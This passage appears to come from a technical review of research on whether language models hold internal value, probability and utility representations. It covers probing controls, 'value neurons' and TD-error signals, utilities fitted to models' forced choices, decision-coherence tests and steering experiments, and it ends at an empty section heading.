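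A control task has to preserve any pattern a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from hidden states at different positions. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes' AUC exceeded that of these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels across whole sequences. Its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task where guessing gives 50%, while its real probes exceeded 99.9%.

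High selectivity rules out memorisation by the probe as the main explanation for its accuracy, but it doesn't show that the probe reads the intended property. A probe for the chance of success might actually read the length of the question, and it would still be highly selective because length doesn't predict random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. A control task also doesn't show whether the later layers use the information.

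*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises control tasks, arguing that they don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, and the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task was substantially lower with hidden states from a random model than with those from a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity, which makes selectivity harder to compare between models.

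### State value and temporal-difference error

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from that point on. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected over one step:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})$$

Here V(s) is the value of state s, r is the reward received during the step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) applies this to a model answering a question. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. The model receives a reward only at the end, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

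In this invented example, a model writes three paragraphs about a maths problem, and γ is 1:

| Stage | Reward | Value afterwards | TD error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model has read the problem | – | 0.4 | – |
| It sets up the right equation | 0 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| It drops a minus sign | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| It gives a wrong answer and stops | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The three errors add up to −0.4, which is the final reward minus the initial value. If the model had still given the right answer, the last error would have been 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. Some dopamine-releasing neurons in animal brains signal errors of this kind, and Xu and colleagues named their "dopamine neurons" after them. In their paper, a neuron is a single coordinate of a hidden state.

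### How Xu and colleagues found the neurons

Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer probe on the hidden states from one layer of a model. They trained it to minimize the TD errors, so that its estimates at successive tokens agree with each other and with the final reward. They then ranked the hidden-state coordinates by the size of their weights in the probe and removed the lowest-ranked ones. In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, the probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the coordinates as with all of them. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

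The predictions are made after the model has read the question but before it writes anything. Across four models and two benchmarks, MATH500 (competition maths) and ARC (science questions), the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67. A linear probe on all the coordinates averaged 0.60, and the model's own stated confidence averaged 0.52. However, question length averaged 0.62, and in Qwen3.5-0.8B it predicted better than the value neurons on both benchmarks (0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500). Xu and colleagues also report the value neurons' results at the best level of pruning, which favours them. At the end of the answer, on a different set of maths problems, AUC was mostly above 0.8.

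Xu and colleagues used a different procedure to find dopamine neurons. They split each answer into paragraphs, had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the proportion of correct completions as the value at that point. The change in value from one paragraph to the next was the TD error. They trained a second probe to predict this error and pruned the coordinates as before. In both training and evaluation, they used only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. Even so, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged only 0.28 across layers, and it fell to 0.15 when they included changes down to 0.1.

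In several illustrated answers, one coordinate in layer 5 rises when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. Xu and colleagues normalise each coordinate by its average and spread over the whole answer, including later paragraphs, so the model could not have read exactly this signal while writing. Even so, using the probe to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

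Value neurons found on one dataset overlap with those found on others far more than expected by chance. A value probe trained on MATH500 also predicted success on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 when question length was used as the predictor. The overlap between models is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues compared only models that share a base model. Qwen-2.5-7B shared about 44% of its top value neurons with each of two versions later trained with rewards, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This suggests that much of the signal was present before the reward training.

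**Ablation.** Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across layers 2 to 5, while removing random coordinates left it at 74.6%. They also tried layer 2 on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
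| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

These effects are large, so the value neurons probably affect performance rather than just correlate with success. But the effects don't show that the neurons matter because they carry value. Removing anything the model needs for long chains of reasoning would produce similar results. Maths answers are also much longer than factual ones, so small errors have more chance to accumulate. If the model uses an estimate of its own progress, removing that estimate should have more specific effects, such as fewer attempts to correct mistakes.

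In another experiment, removing the top 20% of value neurons from earlier layers disrupted the dopamine neuron in layer 5, while removing 20% of coordinates at random barely affected it. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and note that the selected neurons might change with the answers used for training or overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Removing several kinds of unusually large or influential components did much less damage in layer 2, which is some evidence against such an overlap. Xu and colleagues also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but don't give its results.

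### When the reward is 0 or 1, value is a probability

Xu and colleagues call what they found a reward subsystem, which suggests something like utility. But with their rewards, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=1\times P(\text{correct}\mid s)+0\times P(\text{wrong}\mid s)=P(\text{correct}\mid s)$$

Value and probability of success are the same number, so no experiment with these rewards can determine which of them the neurons represent. The TD error is also the change in the probability of success, ignoring the discount factor, which is set very close to 1 for the value probe. Making every correct answer worth 10 points wouldn't separate the two, because AUC depends only on the order of the values, which would stay the same.

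The rewards would have to differ between questions to separate value from the probability of success. Suppose one question is worth 10 points and the model has a 0.3 chance of getting it right, while another is worth 2 points and the chance is 0.9. Their values, calculated as probability times reward, are 3 and 1.8 points. Neurons that carry value should respond more strongly to the 10-point question, and neurons that carry the probability of success should respond more strongly to the 2-point one.

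Until someone runs such a test, probability of success seems the safer interpretation. It fits well with the overlap with the original Qwen model, since a model can learn from ordinary text which problems are hard. Probability of success is closer to confidence in an answer than to event probability. The reward is the experimenters' score for the answer, which needn't match anything the model prefers. Other researchers have looked for preferences more directly by training probes on utilities fitted to a model's own choices.

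### Earlier work on temporal-difference signals

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reported TD errors inside a language model before Xu and colleagues did. Llama 3 70B played a simple game, choosing left or right twice per round and collecting a reward at the end. The model learned from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. A standard learning algorithm based on TD errors predicted its choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards.

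To look for the errors inside the model, Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the algorithm's TD errors. Picking the best of many features across 80 layers tends to exaggerate a correlation, but they also tested how the feature affected the model's behavior. Setting it to zero made the model play significantly worse and less like the learning algorithm. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in that layer did not make the model's choices fit the algorithm less well. They got similar results in a navigation task, using four features with correlations of at least 0.75. The autoencoders were specific to each task and the study covered only one model family, so it is unclear how general the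 features are.

In another of their experiments, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of named places and predicted the next place. TD errors are also useful here, for learning which places tend to follow which. One feature correlated with these errors at 0.60, and zeroing such a feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. A TD signal in a language model can therefore be unrelated to whether outcomes are good or bad.

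In the two-choice game, each choice always led to the same result, except in some runs where the rules changed halfway through. The values of the options therefore differed because the rewards differed, not because of chance. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the reward for success was always 1 and only the probability of success varied. A signal for expected utility would have to respond to both reward and probability.

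## Whether choices combine probability and utility

Researchers can also test for expected utility by recording which options a model chooses. This works even on closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. A model that weights prizes by their probability should gamble on an unlikely prize if it is large enough and refuse if it is too small, and rewording the question shouldn't change its choice. The most capable models come close to this pattern in several settings, but some of the exceptions are strange.

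### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in a model's own choices rather than those of a person in a story. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer as a state of the world, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They count 23 models in the main text and list 33 in an appendix, from small open models to GPT-4o. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the two options because many models favour one letter.

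The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues tested only some of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed close in utility and on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. To turn the choices into numbers, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. Each outcome x has a mean utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y depends on how far apart the two means are compared with the spread:

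$$k=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},\qquad P(\text{choose }x)=\Phi(k)$$

Here Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1.0, a pet parrot has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The fraction is then 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If the kayak's mean were 1.6, the figure would be 98%. The fitting procedure starts from the observed choices and searches for the means and variances that best match them.

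Choices between sure outcomes normally give only a ranking. Here the distances between utilities come from how consistently the model chooses, so two outcomes are far apart if the model nearly always picks the same one. This assumes that consistency reflects the size of the difference in utility, and the resulting distances may not be the ones that matter when the model faces a gamble.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. These choices were all hypothetical. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility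 option more than 60% of the time.

They then trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the hidden states of a model reading that outcome alone. The probes predicted the model's choices more accurately in larger models and in later layers. In larger models, they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The utilities implied by a model's choices can therefore be decoded from its hidden states, at least for outcomes like these.

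However, the list includes both "You receive $500,000" and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. A probe that read only how good people generally consider an outcome would predict many of the choices, and the work on good–bad directions suggests that such information is easy to find. Choices that depart from common opinion would be more revealing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a probe on an open model could predict such departures for outcomes the probe wasn't trained on, it would be reading something closer to the model's own preferences.

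### What a forced choice can hide

A model with no preference between two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". When GPT-4o was unsure, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking one letter is how a model expresses indifference, rather than evidence that it has no real preferences. Averaging over the two orders turned such answers into a 50–50 split and made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

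The improvement has another possible explanation. A model that slightly prefers the kayak but leans strongly towards the letter A will also answer "A" in both orders. Averaging removes the letter's influence, which improves the fit, but it records the weak preference as indifference. The model's next-word probabilities could reveal that preference. If the probability of "A" were 0.99 with the kayak first and 0.93 with the parrot first, the model would slightly favour the kayak, even though its sampled answers would mostly be "A" in both orders.

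Indifference also differs from having no ranking. Someone torn between careers in law and music may remain torn after the law firm adds €100 to its offer, whereas an indifferent person would now choose law. The difference matters because expected utility theory requires a complete ranking. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that agents' preferences can have such gaps, but a forced choice records a gap and indifference in the same way. Researchers could test for a gap by adding a small sum to one outcome and asking again.

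Mazeika and colleagues also varied the prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put long software logs before the question. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated, so they don't depend on one particular prompt. But every variation made the model choose between two outcomes, and other methods can give quite different utilities.

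Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums up to £12. They fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the sum raised to a power ρ. When two of the models rated each sum in a separate prompt, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20. At ρ = 0.2, a model rates a gain ten times as large as only about 1.6 times as good. When the same models rated all the sums in one prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so their ratings were nearly proportional to the sums.

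A model that chose according to its ratings of separate sums would be very cautious. With ρ = 0.2, a sure £2 has a value of 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, while an even chance of £10 or nothing has a value of 0.5 × 10^0.2 ≈ 0.79, so the model should take the £2. But five of the nine chat models that Marks and Vollberg tested took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value in money. Models' own ratings didn't reliably explain their choices better than a utility function over money did. A "utility" inferred from what a model says about feelings may therefore play no part in its choices.

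### Lotteries and means to an end

If a model's fitted utilities work as expected utility theory requires, its utility for a lottery L should equal the lottery's expected utility:

$$U(L)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim L}[U(o)]$$

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models combine probability and utility by having them choose between lotteries and other outcomes, which gave each lottery a utility of its own. For example, if a model's other choices give $100 a utility of 1.2 and $0 a utility of −0.4, a lottery with a 50% chance of each should have a utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.4. The average gap between the lotteries' own utilities and the calculated ones was smaller in larger models.

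The fit didn't guarantee this result. The distances between utilities came from inconsistent choices, and nothing in the Thurstonian model forces them to predict how a lottery compares with a sure outcome. But part of the trend may be due to noise, since small models answer less consistently, which makes the utilities on both sides of the equation less precise. And a 50–50 lottery can't show that a model uses the stated chances, because a model that ignored them and took a simple average would also pass. A better test is to compare a 10% and a 90% chance of the same prize.

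In other lotteries, the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap between these two values was again smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was −0.68. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models do more than apply a formula to stated numbers.

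The experimenters needed a probability for each candidate to calculate the weighted average, but they don't give the source of these probabilities in their description of the experiment. The probabilities may not have mattered much. If three candidates have utilities of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, any set of weights gives an average between 0.9 and 1.2, and a model that simply considers a Democratic win good might give it a utility in that range. As with the risk calculation by Zou and colleagues, repeating the calculation with equal weights would show whether the probabilities contribute anything.

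Another experiment tested whether models value some things as means to others. Mazeika and colleagues designed 20 small Markov processes, systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each had two starting states and two final states. In an invented example, working hard leads to a promotion with probability 0.7, and coasting does so with probability 0.2. If a promotion is worth 10 and no promotion is worth 0, then

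$$V(\text{work hard})=0.7\times10=7,\qquad V(\text{coast})=0.2\times10=2$$

The experimenters fitted utilities to a model's choices among the four states, then searched for the rewards on the two final states that best reproduced all four utilities. The mismatch between the fitted and reproduced utilities was smaller in larger models. With unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the mismatch stayed high even in large models.

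The comparison shows that the procedure can't fit just any four numbers. The description doesn't make clear whether the models saw the unrealistic probabilities. If they did, they kept valuing hard work as though it were still likely to succeed, which would mean that they weren't using the probabilities they were given. If only the experimenters' calculation used those probabilities, the result shows that the models' utilities fit the way the world usually works. A model could have learned such utilities without weighing outcomes by their probability, because people write approvingly of both hard work and promotions.

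### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, stated the payoffs and asked whether a single degree of belief could explain everything a model said and chose about an uncertain fact. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of the game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

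Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked for a probability as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under stated conditions: four probability thresholds, four ratios of error severity, and four bets. A rational agent that values every point equally should make the same decision in matching versions.

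Take a threshold of 33%, a missed case that costs twice as much as a needless test, and a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Let p be the probability of disease. The needless test costs 1 and happens with probability 1 − p, while the missed case costs 2 and happens with probability p. Screening is therefore better when 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3. The expected gain from the bet is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive under exactly the same condition. Two patients show the agreement:

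| Question | Patient with p = 0.25 | Patient with p = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen if the probability is at least 33%? | No | Yes |
| Expected cost of screening | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Expected cost of not screening | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Expected gain from the bet | −0.25 | +0.20 |

With a ratio of r to 1 instead of 2 to 1, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

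They assumed that a model has one hidden degree of belief z for each case and that this belief makes each answer more or less likely. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{1-P(\text{yes}\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with β positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated α and β for each question on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse.

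For highly capable models, these predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the single probability a model gave when asked accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of all its other answers together.

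A curve fitted separately to each question could fit well even if the model used payoffs inconsistently. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted one shared rule, in which a decision depends on how far the model's belief is above or below the threshold that the payoffs imply. They fitted the rule on two of the three formats, such as thresholds and bets, and predicted decisions in the third, and they did the same with the three domains. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models. Since the rule contains both the belief and the payoffs, this is the best behavioural evidence so far that a model's choices depend on the two in the right proportions.

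In weaker models, the format changed the decision. Their probability threshold was often higher for accepting a bet than for recommending the equivalent screening. Smolin and Wilder note that this might be risk aversion, since the word "bet" could make a possible loss more prominent. These format effects were largely absent in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Where the pattern breaks down

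The St. Petersburg game is a good test of whether cautious choices come from a stable way of valuing gambles. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected prize is infinite:

$$\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac14\times4+\tfrac18\times8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

People nevertheless offer only small sums to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. With moderately random sampling, 26 gave a finite amount, and the median was $10.

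An agent with a stable utility function could well offer $10. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, the huge but unlikely prizes add little to the game's value for that agent. But Huang and colleagues also tested a version that stops after 20 tosses. Its expected value is $21, one dollar for each of the 21 ways it can end, and 26 of the 28 models bid according to that figure in this version.

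The shortened game never pays more than the full game and sometimes pays less, so nobody who prefers more money to less should offer more for it. Yet about half of the models had offered $10 or less for the full game, so at least eleven must have bid more for the shortened one. No utility function that increases with money can produce both bids. Most likely, the models answer the famous full game with the kind of number people give, but calculate their bid for the shortened game.

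Other variations produced similar jumps. When the models had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price, about half bid $100 per game, the most they could afford. Asking a model to imagine being human lowered some bids, but its response pattern stayed in the same category in 65% of comparisons.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people with an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, behaved much like the agent. The correlation with the agent was between 0.86 and 1 for leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and below 0.5 for leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1. Comparisons between versions of the same open models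 suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

A model can choose rationally even if its choices correlate only weakly with expected payoff, because a cautious agent can reasonably turn down a bet with a favorable expected payoff. Conversational models often changed their choice when the two options swapped places or when the same problem was framed as losses instead of gains, though reasoning models mostly didn't. One utility function combined with one set of probabilities can't produce these shifts, so they are stronger evidence of irrationality than a low correlation is.

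Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated chances with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the model had to estimate the chances itself. All the leading models shifted away from the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and the shift was dramatic in conversational models but much smaller in reasoning models. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to classic problems on which people depart from expected value, so the effects may differ in size for everyday decisions.

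Small models often fail to combine probability and utility even when the prompt contains everything they need. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six open models with up to 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from finance, medicine, education and other fields. They first asked for the probability of an event from the evidence alone. Then, in a new conversation, they added the penalties for the two types of error and asked for both a probability and a decision. In one case, a student had failed every course so far. The penalty was 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so support was the better choice if the probability of dropping out was at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

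When the models gave only a short answer, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The stated probability also moved when the costs appeared, by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain. Under expected utility theory it should not move, because the cost of missing a dropout is no evidence about whether the student will drop out. This shift also makes it harder to find separate probability and utility signals in such models, since a change in the stakes would probably move both.

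Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on decisions that followed correctly from each model's own initial estimates. This reduced contradictions in every model, including in fields it hadn't trained on. But when the test presented costs in a format not used in training, such as a choice between a sure payment and an uncertain one, short answers still contradicted the stated probability 16% to 43% of the time. The models had therefore learned the rule only in part, and some of what they learned was specific to the training formats.

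A further test replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail in half of the items. The untrained models, again giving short answers, correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of all items. A model can't calculate both expected costs from the prompt when a cost is missing, so one that decides anyway must be guessing the cost or using some other method.

### Why choices support only an "as if" claim

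When a belief and a set of payoffs predict a model's choices, the model acts *as if* it were combining them. Smolin and Wilder claim only this and leave open what internal states produce the behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether such predictability is enough for belief. It isn't enough to show what happens inside the model, because different calculations can lead to the same choices.

The screening decision shows how. Let r be the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a needless test. The table gives three ways of reaching the decision for a patient with p = 0.4 and r = 2:

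| Method | Rule for screening | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare expected costs | rp > 1 − p | 0.8 > 0.6 |
| Compare the probability with a cutoff | p > 1/(r + 1) | 0.40 > 0.33 |
| Add logarithms | ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln r > 0 | −0.41 + 0.69 = 0.28 |

The rules are algebraically equivalent, so they agree for every patient and every ratio. But only a system that compares expected costs has to compute them. A system that uses the cutoff never multiplies the probability by anything, and one that uses logarithms only adds. These decisions alone would not distinguish the systems, except perhaps by how often each errs in close cases. Internally, however, making both costs ten times as large would make an expected cost ten times as large and leave the cutoff and the sum of logarithms unchanged.

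A model may also use a shortcut that works for one kind of problem. In the shortened St. Petersburg game, multiplying each of the 21 prizes by its probability and adding the results gives $21, but so does the rule "number of tosses plus one", which a model could have learned from discussions of the game. Huang and colleagues say that their experiments can't identify the internal source of the behaviour.

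Estimates of risk attitude from choices have the same problem, because they depend on the formula as well as on the chooser. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, a standard account of how people treat gambles, to their human participants' choices. One version put the risk parameter at 0.04, which means extreme caution, and the other put it at 0.87, which is close to the neutral value of 1. In the second version, the remaining departures came from people choosing almost at random when facing losses. Both versions fitted the data about equally well.

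A further complication is that language models can do the arithmetic in writing. Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the model to give its reasoning before its answer. If the model writes "0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is more than 0.6, so screen", it can read the product back from the text. It then needn't compute the product in the hidden states from which it predicts the final answer. The contrast between short and reasoned answers in Yamin and colleagues' experiment suggests that written reasoning matters. When the untrained versions of Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models reasoned in writing first, only 5% to 8% of their decisions were contradictory.

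Even a model's belief about a probability can form while it writes out its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A probe on the hidden states before the reasoning began could at best have found an earlier version of the belief that the model eventually acted on.

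Tests that allow only a short answer avoid this complication. Mazeika and colleagues' models replied with a single letter, and Huang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in most of their models and asked for only a number. Any weighing of chances and prizes must therefore have happened in the hidden states. The lottery results are less precise than Smolin and Wilder's predictions, but they are a better guide to where researchers might find a model combining probability and utility internally.

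## Steering what a model values

A model's choices can fit expected utility theory without showing which internal quantities produce them. Steering can help identify those quantities. If a direction in a model's hidden states represents how much the model values an option, pushing the option's hidden states along that direction should make the model more likely to choose it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested utility directions by their effect on what a model wrote. By 2026, researchers were steering models' choices, and could control one model's almost completely but another's hardly at all.

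### Five ways to find a utility direction

Zou and colleagues compared five methods on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B:

| Method | How it finds the direction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt difference | Subtract the hidden state for "Hate" from the one for "Love" | Ranks and steers well, but removing the direction costs no noticeable accuracy |
| Principal component | Find the direction along which unlabelled scenarios vary most | Clear effects in all three tests |
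| K-means | Sort unlabelled scenarios into two clusters and subtract one centre from the other | Clear effects in all three tests |
| Mean difference | Subtract the average hidden state of bad scenarios from that of good ones | Best overall |
| Logistic regression | Train a classifier to separate good from bad scenarios and use its weights | Highest accuracy, but little or no effect when steering |

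Logistic regression can classify well using features that correlate with utility but that the model doesn't act on. The steering results depend on a separate sentiment classifier, which judged whether the 40-token continuation steered up or the one steered down was more positive.

The sentiment classifier can show that a direction affects the tone of the model's writing. Both continuations start from the same half-scenario, so if steering did nothing, the one steered upward would score as more positive only about half the time. But tone is a rough guide to how good an outcome is. For example, "I sobbed when the doctor said the tumour was gone" describes good news in sad words.

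The test also doesn't separate utility from probability. Suppose the half-scenario is "I bought a raffle ticket and" and the upward version continues "won a car". Steering may have made the model treat good outcomes as more likely, without changing how good it considers a car to be. So a direction for optimism would also pass this test.

Venkatesh also used a valence score as the outcome measure, in three small models. Adding a "good news" direction made neutral prompts more positive, and subtracting it made 70% to 84% of them more negative. This is good evidence that the direction can control valence, but the experiment didn't test whether it affects the models' choices.

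### From tone to choice

Tone can nevertheless affect a later choice, because a model reads what it has already written. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated this route from a more direct one. They built a valence direction for each of seven open models by comparing hidden states for passages about pleasant feelings, such as serenity, with those for passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread. Each model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names six times each, with steering on for one zone and off for the other, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. The model then chose which zone to continue in, with steering off.

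Upward steering made the models write more positively about a zone and choose it more often. When Berg and Kaiser fed the finished text back through each model without steering, the text alone still shifted the choice. Keeping the stored computations from the steered run shifted it further in most of the models.

In a second design, the model wrote every passage without steering, and Berg and Kaiser steered it only while it reread the passages about one zone. The model's choice still followed the steering, even though the text was the same in all conditions. This effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. A sentiment classifier would have missed it because it uses only the text.

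The experiment also gives evidence about whose utility a direction represents. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a woman called Maya made them, then steered the passages about her. In the three models they tested, this moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did (the ratios were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99). Steering also changed the models' predictions for Sam, who had never been to either zone. The models seem to treat the induced valence mainly as a quality of the zone that makes it attractive to anyone.

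Versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training suggest that a model can represent valence before valence affects its choices. The valence directions were nearly parallel across these versions, but steering had little effect on choice in the base model. The effect grew mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But the base model also responded little to the written descriptions, so it may have been bad at answering the question.

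### A preference vector from the model's own choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from choices instead of emotional passages. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They then fitted a utility for each task using the same Thurstonian model as Mazeika and colleagues, so "utility" here is inferred from the language model's own choices.

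Next, they showed the model each task alone and recorded its hidden state x at the end of the user's message. In Gemma, this was the end-of-turn token, a special token that closes the message. A linear probe predicts the task's utility from that state:

$$\hat{\mu}=w^{\top}x+b$$

The list of weights w is the preference vector. Gilg and colleagues fitted it on 4,000 tasks, fewer than the 5,376 coordinates of Gemma's hidden state. To limit overfitting, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and used 1,000 other tasks to choose the strength of the penalty.

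On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the test tasks came from a topic absent from training, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate text encoder, which represents the content of a task but plays no role in the model's choices, did worse for both models.

A probe could still reach such figures by detecting how people generally regard a task. Gilg and colleagues therefore changed what the model preferred while keeping the task the same. In one test, they put a ten-sentence biography before the tasks and changed only the sentence about the person's interests, for example from fascination with talks on AI to boredom with them. The probe ranked the task matching that sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

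They also gave the models personas, or characters described in the prompt, including an evil one who enjoys suffering. Gemma's probe scored conversations about harmful tasks 4.52 points *below* matched harmless ones with no persona, but 1.15 points above them with the evil persona. With the text encoder, the harmful conversations still scored lower under the evil persona, though the gap narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01. The reversal in Gemma's probe is strong evidence that the vector can follow the current persona's preferences. However, it appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of a conversation that already contained an answer. In the other cases the gap shrank without reversing.

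### Steering one task up and the other down

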